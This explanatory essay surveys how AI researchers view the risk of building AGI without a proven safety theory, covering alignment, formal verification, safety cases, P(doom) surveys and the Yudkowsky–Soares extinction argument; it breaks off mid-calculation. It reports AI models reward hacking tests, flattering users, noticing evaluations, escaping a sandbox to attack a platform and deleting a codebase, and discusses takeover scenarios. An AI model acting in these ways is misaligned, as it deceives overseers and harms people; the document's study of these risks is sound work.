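# Alarm and calm among AI researchers about building AGI without a proven safety theory

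## What it means to build AGI without a proven safety theory

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it. None has a proven safety theory, meaning tested knowledge that would let them show, before building a system, that it will stay safe and controllable. AI researchers know this. Some call for a halt, some are frightened but keep building, some think the risk is worth taking, and some see no cause for alarm.

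Definitions of AGI vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than a hundred people from 13 countries helped write, defines it as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, including most economically valuable remote work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow quickly from AGI, because an AGI could do AI research and help design a better successor, which could then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, and researchers call it an intelligence explosion.

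P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, but people's figures often measure different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosophers Vold and Harris found that academic definitions of existential risk are just as loose. Almost everyone counts extinction, and most also count some outcomes that people would survive. Someone who expects humans to live on comfortably under the rule of machines could honestly report a P(doom) near zero or near one, depending on the definition they use.

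### Why nobody can simply set an AI system's goals

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. With an ordinary program, this mostly takes careful coding. A programmer writes the instructions, and anyone who wants to know why the program did something can look for the line of code that caused it.

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which turn an input into an output by arithmetic. Training starts with random weights, measures how far the output is from a target, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the data and the scoring but not the weights, and no one can read the system's purpose from any single weight.

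Engineers can influence a network's goals only through the scoring, and the score is always a stand-in for what they want. If they reward a chatbot for answers users approve of, it can learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, and the company's tests had missed this. The Singapore Consensus describes a model that wrote "let's hack" in its working notes and then produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems.

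Working out a system's goals afterwards is no easier. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do, but in July 2026 the Singapore contributors still thought it unclear how often this beats simpler methods. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not treat the good behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of alignment, because the model's output so often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have, so most alignment research works only on behaviour.

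Vold and Harris give an argument for why this would matter more in a superintelligence. They start from the premises that it is possible to build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence and that people may be unable to control such a system. They add that a system's capability does not determine its aims (the orthogonality thesis), and that almost any aim gives a system reason to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as improving itself, some of which would conflict with human interests (the instrumental convergence thesis). They conclude that people could build an AI that threatens human existence, but they claim only that this is possible and decline to assign it a probability.

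### Four meanings of "proven safe"

The strictest standard is a mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues write that this would require a specification of which outcomes count as safe, a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to that model. A weaker guarantee would only set an upper limit on the probability of failure. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023) and call proof the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, people could demand a proof of safety for each action an AI recommends, even if they cannot understand the AI itself.

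Part of what they hoped for has happened. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than seven hundred AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them with versions written for a computer to check. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain why the same machinery does not yield assurances of safety so readily. Write V(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x for s steps, does something forbidden". Then:

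- P is unsafe if there is some x and some s for which V(P, x, s) holds.
- P is safe if V(P, x, s) fails for every x and every s.

A single bad input shows that a program is unsafe, but no list of harmless inputs, however long, shows that a program is safe. That takes a proof covering every case, and Alan Turing's 1936 work on undecidability implies that no method will certify every safe program. Better AI does not remove this limit. Kang and Kim prove that any automated search that gives up after a computable number of attempts will find no flaw in infinitely many unsafe programs.

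The theorem rules out only a general method. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed with proof in mind. Even *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a pessimistic paper, allows that someone could check a single fixed AGI, but it rules out an algorithm that carries the check forward through every change the system makes to itself. The amount of computation needed is another obstacle. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case the work required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the network.

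The specification is probably the bigger problem. Nobody has stated mathematically what it means for a system acting in the world to leave people unharmed and in charge, and a proof that relies on a faulty world model guarantees little about the real world. At present, formal methods can help with the software around a model, such as the code meant to contain it. The Singapore contributors judge that these methods cannot give strong assurance about how a frontier model will behave.

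Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases rather than mathematical proofs of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted templates for them.

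Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases leave out much of the method they are named after. A proper safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is fit to release because tests found nothing disqualifying. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its development, and that it would not be enough to report that the test planes had stayed in the air. In one AI template, they found that the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rested directly on test results, with no argument to connect the two.

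The events of July 2026 show why that missing argument matters. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment in which its agents were attempting hacking exercises. Kang and Kim recount that the agents escaped by chaining together previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Today's systems have safety cases of a kind, but these fall well below the standard of the industries that invented them. Nobody knows how to write one for superintelligence. It would need evidence about the worst a system might do when it is more capable than its examiners, and established tests cannot provide that evidence with high confidence even for present models. Using a second AI as the examiner raises the same question about that AI.

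Broad scientific agreement is a looser standard, and today's systems come close to meeting it on one point. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. This reassurance depends on the systems being weak, so it lapses as capabilities grow. It also dates from February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. No similar agreement exists for superintelligence. The Singapore contributors agreed on a list of research priorities, and they wrote that the science does not yet adequately cover some severe risks.

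The last standard is a record of safe operation. Millions of people have used chatbots for years without a catastrophe, which is some evidence of safety. But an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, and participants in a single public competition found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. The main problem is that a record is evidence only about similar systems in similar conditions. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) recognized this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where he discussed machines that might one day learn to run a nuclear war. They could not learn from real wars, he wrote, because enough experience to train them "would probably see humanity already wiped out". The weapons would also have changed by the time anyone had gathered the experience. Superintelligence cannot meet this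 standard in advance, because no amount of research can give a system a record before it exists.

### A short history of the worry

In June 1863 the future novelist Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and plants, and that people were giving them ever more power to regulate themselves. He thought it was only a question of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world". In 1951 Turing, by then a founder of computer science, told the public to expect that intelligent machines would eventually "take control".

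Wiener treated Butler's prophecy as something closer to an engineering problem. He answered the many people who dismissed Butler because they thought nothing could come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. Checkers programs, he replied, could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Designers lose track of how such machines reach their conclusions, and the machines may act too fast for anyone to step in. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. He wrote that builders had therefore better be sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the alignment problem and have restated it many times, with examples not much better than Wiener's.

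For decades afterwards, mainly film-makers took up the subject. Academic interest revived in the 2010s with the success of neural networks, and the subject reached the front pages on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was short to overcome the difficulty people can have in voicing concern about the most severe risks. The short wording probably also let people sign who disagreed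 about the probability of extinction or about whether to stop building AI, since it mentions neither.

P(doom) was a specialists' term until September 2026, when a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected older estimates: 10% to 20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios observed that inside a lab, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most readers heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

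### The three parts of alarm

Alarm about AI combines a belief that the danger is probably serious, a feeling of fear or urgency, and a judgment that the danger calls for action now. These often occur together, but a person can have some without the others.

In his letter, Butler called for immediate "war to the death" and urged his readers to destroy every machine without exception, but he does not sound afraid. At one point he pictures a fertile union between two steam engines. He foresaw a permanent loss of human power, which many people would now count as doom, but he forecast no suffering. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat horses and dogs, and he thought humans would probably be better off domesticated than in their "present wild state".

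Someone can also think the risk is high without opposing building AGI. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, yet he owns a company that trains frontier models. The probability is harder to separate from the feeling. Hinton told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. If he is right, a stated P(doom) is itself partly a feeling.

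## How many AI researchers are alarmed

In surveys, the share of AI researchers who are alarmed ranges from 3% to about half, depending on what counts as alarm. About 3% say their biggest worry about AI is extinction or a similar catastrophe. Between 38% and 51% think there is at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. None of the large surveys measured belief, fear and desire for action in the same people, and the two largest are more than two years old.

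### The probabilities researchers give

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely respondents thought it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who saw this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

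AI Impacts randomly gave the other respondents one of two variations. One asked only about the next 100 years. The median was again 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean as 14.4%. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The higher figure is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The narrower question probably made the outcome seem more likely by bringing a mechanism to mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods accepts that answers shift with the wording, and gives this as the reason for asking in several ways.

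*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. It is less clear which outcomes they had in mind. AI Impacts chose a broad phrase to cover any outcome that effectively ends humanity's story, and it concedes that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote in other disasters.

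People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest estimate, 5%, equalled the median in the AI Impacts survey, and the highest was 95%. The answers again depended on how the outcome was defined. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

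The summit figure is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, since few people build a career around a danger they consider negligible. The audience at a public Harvard University event on existential risk from AI gave an even higher median, in the 40–60% range, before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this audience and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed partly to self-selection. The organisers also changed the question slightly and offered ranges as answers, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

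### The worries researchers name first

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%. The team deliberately avoided asking for probabilities, and one of its free-text questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

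Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers lie in how people use it. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits outweigh or roughly equal the risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater.

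The 3.4% is probably too low as a count of people whose main worry is advanced AI going wrong. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% safety in general and 1.0% human disempowerment. One answer filed under safety was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." The five shares may overlap, because the team could give a single answer up to three labels. Together they cover between 4% and 12% of respondents, a small minority even at the upper end. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story".

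Much of this calm seems to come from doubt that AGI is coming. When the UCL team asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. The doubters were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%).

Yet the people who expected AGI were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI evidently makes some researchers more worried and others more eager to move fast.

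### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

The AI Impacts figure of 5% is a probability, while the UCL figure of 3% is a share of people, and a single researcher can contribute to both. Journalists and campaigners have nevertheless used the first as evidence that researchers fear extinction and the second as evidence that they do not.

A computer-vision researcher could think there is a 5% chance that AI will ever cause human extinction or something comparable, and a 90% chance that AI-generated videos, like those her relatives already share, will distort elections within a few years. If AI Impacts asked her for a probability of extinction, she would write 5%. If UCL asked what one thing worried her most, she would write "fake videos", which the team would classify as misinformation. Her answers are consistent, but if every AI researcher gave them, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would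 report that nobody put existential risk first.

Conversely, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% but expects AI to go well in every other respect might still name extinction as their main worry. The share of people who rank a danger first therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how likely they think it is. It mostly measures how the danger compares in their minds with the alternatives, which for existential risk include harms that are already happening.

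The 87% figure is also consistent with a good deal of concern. The imaginary researcher could expect AI to cure diseases and conclude that the benefits balance the risks, including her 5%. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) found that this sort of mixed view is the most common. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and grouped them statistically by how large they thought AI's risks and benefits were. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 40.9% were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Only 20.6% were simply positive and 9.5% sceptical, and almost all the rest fell into a group labelled ambiguous. Bao and colleagues were studying AI's effects on society in general, so their ambivalent group need not expect a catastrophe, but it is hard to call the profession calm when two-fifths of respondents see high risks.

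### The dispute over asking for probabilities

Some researchers think that asking people for a probability of extinction creates much of the concern it is meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as a machine able to outperform a human on every possible task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify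 how AI would cause it.

More generally, O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how differently they think about risk.

AI Impacts points out that its respondents' estimates differ so widely that most must be some way off, and it does not defend the respondents as forecasters. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives two reasons for collecting the estimates anyway. The first is that even rough guesses are enough to refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The second is that governments have to bet on some view of the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology or rush it, and the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are a better basis for that than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Both sides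 therefore agree that 5% is not a measurement of the danger, but they disagree about whether it is a good measurement of opinion.

One experiment gives reason to doubt that people who put the risk of extinction at 5% mean that number literally. Karger and colleagues (2023, discussed by AI Impacts) first told people how unlikely some rare events are (lightning kills about one person in 300,000, for example), then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. Perhaps people who write 5% just mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

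AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. It is also hard to see what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant if 5% meant almost nothing. If careful thought led to the tiny numbers, people who had thought hard about AI's effects should have given lower estimates than everyone else, but theirs were similar or slightly higher. These are good replies, though an obvious test would be to ask AI researchers the "1 in X" question.

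#### Who chooses to answer

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored AI Impacts' invitation to take its survey because she does not usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. Other critics point out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as an existential threat.

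To reduce this kind of bias, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it mentioned extinction. AI Impacts did find some skew in who took part. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

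The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have responded out of passion for the subject, and their median answer was still 5%.

The share giving 10% or more is easier to inflate than the median. Suppose people with estimates that high were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If their true share is *p*, their share of the responses will be 3*p* / (3*p* + 1 − *p*), which equals 40% when *p* is about 18%. So even with a bias this large, more than one researcher in six would give at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

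The UCL survey is at least as exposed to the problem. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The rates differ because they count respondents differently. 7,595 people started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% rate for its own survey includes anyone who answered at least one question, so it is fairer to compare it with 7.6%. The UCL team offered no payment and assumes that some self-selection occurred. Its respondents may have been unusually interested in AI's social effects, which would tend to raise the share who named misinformation or jobs.

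### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than most definitions set.

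Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than software. They expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and want more caution.

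For seven of Field's nine statements, the table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
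| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

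The clusters are tendencies, and many people partly fit both. Since 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to believe both that a danger deserves serious work and that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate.

The large gaps between safety researchers and everyone else are based on very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

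#### When to build AGI

Field also asked when people should build AGI. The options were "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and "as fast as possible". Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided. About 36% of them preferred rapid development, but the group was so small that this was only a handful of people. Field found little consensus within or between the groups.

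Answers to this question correlated with beliefs about control. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while people who thought we should never build it averaged 1.8. So some of the apparent disagreement about how much risk to accept may be about whether the off switch will work. People who want AGI for other reasons may also persuade themselves that the switch will work.

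#### Does unfamiliarity explain the calm?

At least 37% of respondents to Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal leads to certain intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that figure covers only those who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Another group knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the true figure is probably higher than 37%.

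Respondents who knew less about AI safety concepts were less concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

This may be true of some people, but the survey does not show it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who finds the subject far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary, while someone frightened by it may read a lot about it. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about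 ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their concern to a lack of knowledge.

Researchers can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI.

In a small experiment, Field had each respondent read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, and then rate the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Still, if researchers were calm mainly because they didn't know the arguments, one might expect an introduction to them to have a clearer effect. The AI Impacts results also suggest that ignorance isn't the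 main reason, since people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else.

### How old the evidence is

AI Impacts surveyed researchers less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the UCL survey closed in July 2024. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon". But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the researchers who answered in 2023 as its human benchmark.

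The survey answers about whether AGI is feasible are probably the most out of date. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce it. If many respondents were calm because they thought AGI was remote, the progress of the past two years should have made some of them less calm. That progress may also have reassured people who expected more capable systems to have caused a disaster by now.

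More recent evidence is more limited. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. MIT Sloan describes a study of 272 international experts who judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels society normally tolerates.

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. If the respondents are typical, most researchers now want slower development, as do most Americans, 64% of whom think AI is developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). This does not mean that most researchers expect a catastrophe, because people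 can want a slowdown for the sake of jobs or elections.

The large surveys also reached few of the people who build the most capable systems. In the UCL sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The best recent sign of opinion inside frontier AI companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of their employees had signed by the end of July. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

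But a petition's signatures don't show how many people chose not to sign. The signatories also asked only for a way to make stopping possible, not for anyone to stop, and someone with a P(doom) of 1% could support that as easily as someone with a P(doom) of 50%.

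## The view that AGI should not be built yet

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow AI development. Other people want companies to stop now, though not necessarily permanently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who made the best-known case for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hope people will build superintelligence once they know how to choose its goals.

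Yudkowsky and Soares think that building AGI with today's methods would almost certainly end in disaster. Others think that even a small chance of disaster is reason enough to stop, and some object that nobody asked the public for permission. Someone can accept any one of these arguments without the others.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. They do not say when anyone will build it or how people would die. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, explains their distinction between hard and easy predictions in his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. You can easily predict that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat you, even though its moves are hard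 to predict.

Their argument has four steps:

1. Training does not let developers choose an AI's goals, so a superintelligence would have goals that nobody intended.
2. It could achieve those goals better without people around.
3. It would be capable enough to defeat any attempt to correct or stop it.
4. The first failure would therefore be final, so alignment methods would have to work the first time they faced a real test.

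#### Training does not give control over goals

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI trained to paint a barn red might end up liking bright colours, smooth arm movements or its owner's approving looks. Any of these would get the barn painted, so good results in training do not reveal which of them the AI likes. The differences would matter once the AI was smarter and had other ways to get what it liked.

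Their main evidence is evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar, friendship and sex instead. Those tastes led to children in the conditions our ancestors lived in, but modern people can satisfy them without having any. Yudkowsky once asked his Twitter followers to imagine paying $1 so that a million children born next year would each carry one of their chromosomes. Genetically, this would be like having tens of thousands of children, yet 48.9% of the more than 1,500 people who answered said no. (The authors advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".)

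A squirrel hoards nuts without knowing anything about winter, because that instinct could evolve more easily than the ability to plan ahead. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* suggests that chatbots flatter users for a similar reason, because training could produce an urge to please more easily than concern for the user's welfare.

One objection is that natural selection is the wrong comparison. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding. Unlike evolution, a breeder has a goal, watches for bad traits and changes course. People bred friendly dogs without understanding genetics, which makes it more plausible that training can produce an AI that behaves well in familiar conditions. But breeders can select only for behaviour they see, and they have never had to breed an animal cleverer than themselves. The comparison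 therefore weakens the claim that an AI's goals will be alien, but it does not show that good behaviour would survive a large increase in the AI's power.

#### A superintelligence could defeat correction

A superintelligence could kill people without hating them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". An AI might also have reason to stop people from building a rival superintelligence.

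People could try to switch it off, but shutting down one machine would not stop a program that has copied itself across the internet. Adler quotes Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI but agrees that an AI system will probably escape from a lab eventually and do significant damage. Lee doubts that the damage could amount to extinction, partly because he doubts that such high intelligence makes so much difference. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the point on which Lee and the book agree, but the hundreds of agents involved came nowhere near disempowering humanity.

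The comparison with Stockfish hides this disagreement because Stockfish starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent. Even a perfect player loses from a bad enough position. An AI would start with no army, factories or legal rights, and it is unclear how far intelligence can make up for that. People are improving its position by giving AI agents access to money, code and company networks. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

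#### A first failure cannot be repaired

Most engineers learn from failures. Early aviators jumped off hills in bad gliders, some died, and the survivors built better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could also solve alignment by trial and error if they could survive the errors. But developers have to test their methods before an AI is able to kill everyone, and the methods have to keep working once it can.

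*A Closer Look at Before and After* describes someone who is considering making a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country, and who tests him first as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that is easy to fool differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity. They could also try to read the AI's thoughts and predict how it would behave with more power, but this would depend on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory.

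The authors do not think succeeding on the first try is impossible. Engineers have landed spacecraft on planets whose conditions they could only approximate in tests. But they relied on well-tested physics and still lost some spacecraft, including the Mars Polar Lander. After such a loss, a space agency can pay for another attempt.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks how the authors can be so sure that every available method will fall short. Developers might get help from AIs at roughly human level, use safeguards to gain time, or even make deals with AIs whose goals differ from theirs. Adler considers another possibility, detecting a misaligned system early and turning it off before it can escape, but the detection method would have to work on the first try. Adler suspects that such layers of protection would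 add some safety but would not want to bet so much on them.

I find MacAskill's question hard to answer on the book's behalf.

Having only one chance makes a mistake far worse, but it does not show how likely the mistake is. Conditions after the change might resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter, and nobody knows enough about these systems to say whether they would. The argument supports a serious risk of catastrophe better than it supports the near-certainty in the book's title.

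### The argument from a modest probability

Adler is not certain that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but thinks certainty is the wrong standard, because even a 1–2% chance that superintelligence kills everyone would be "an absolutely outlandish probability to tolerate" if people could do anything about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a 10% chance would be enough to justify a worldwide halt. It notes that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

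How small would the risk have to be before it was acceptable? Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000,

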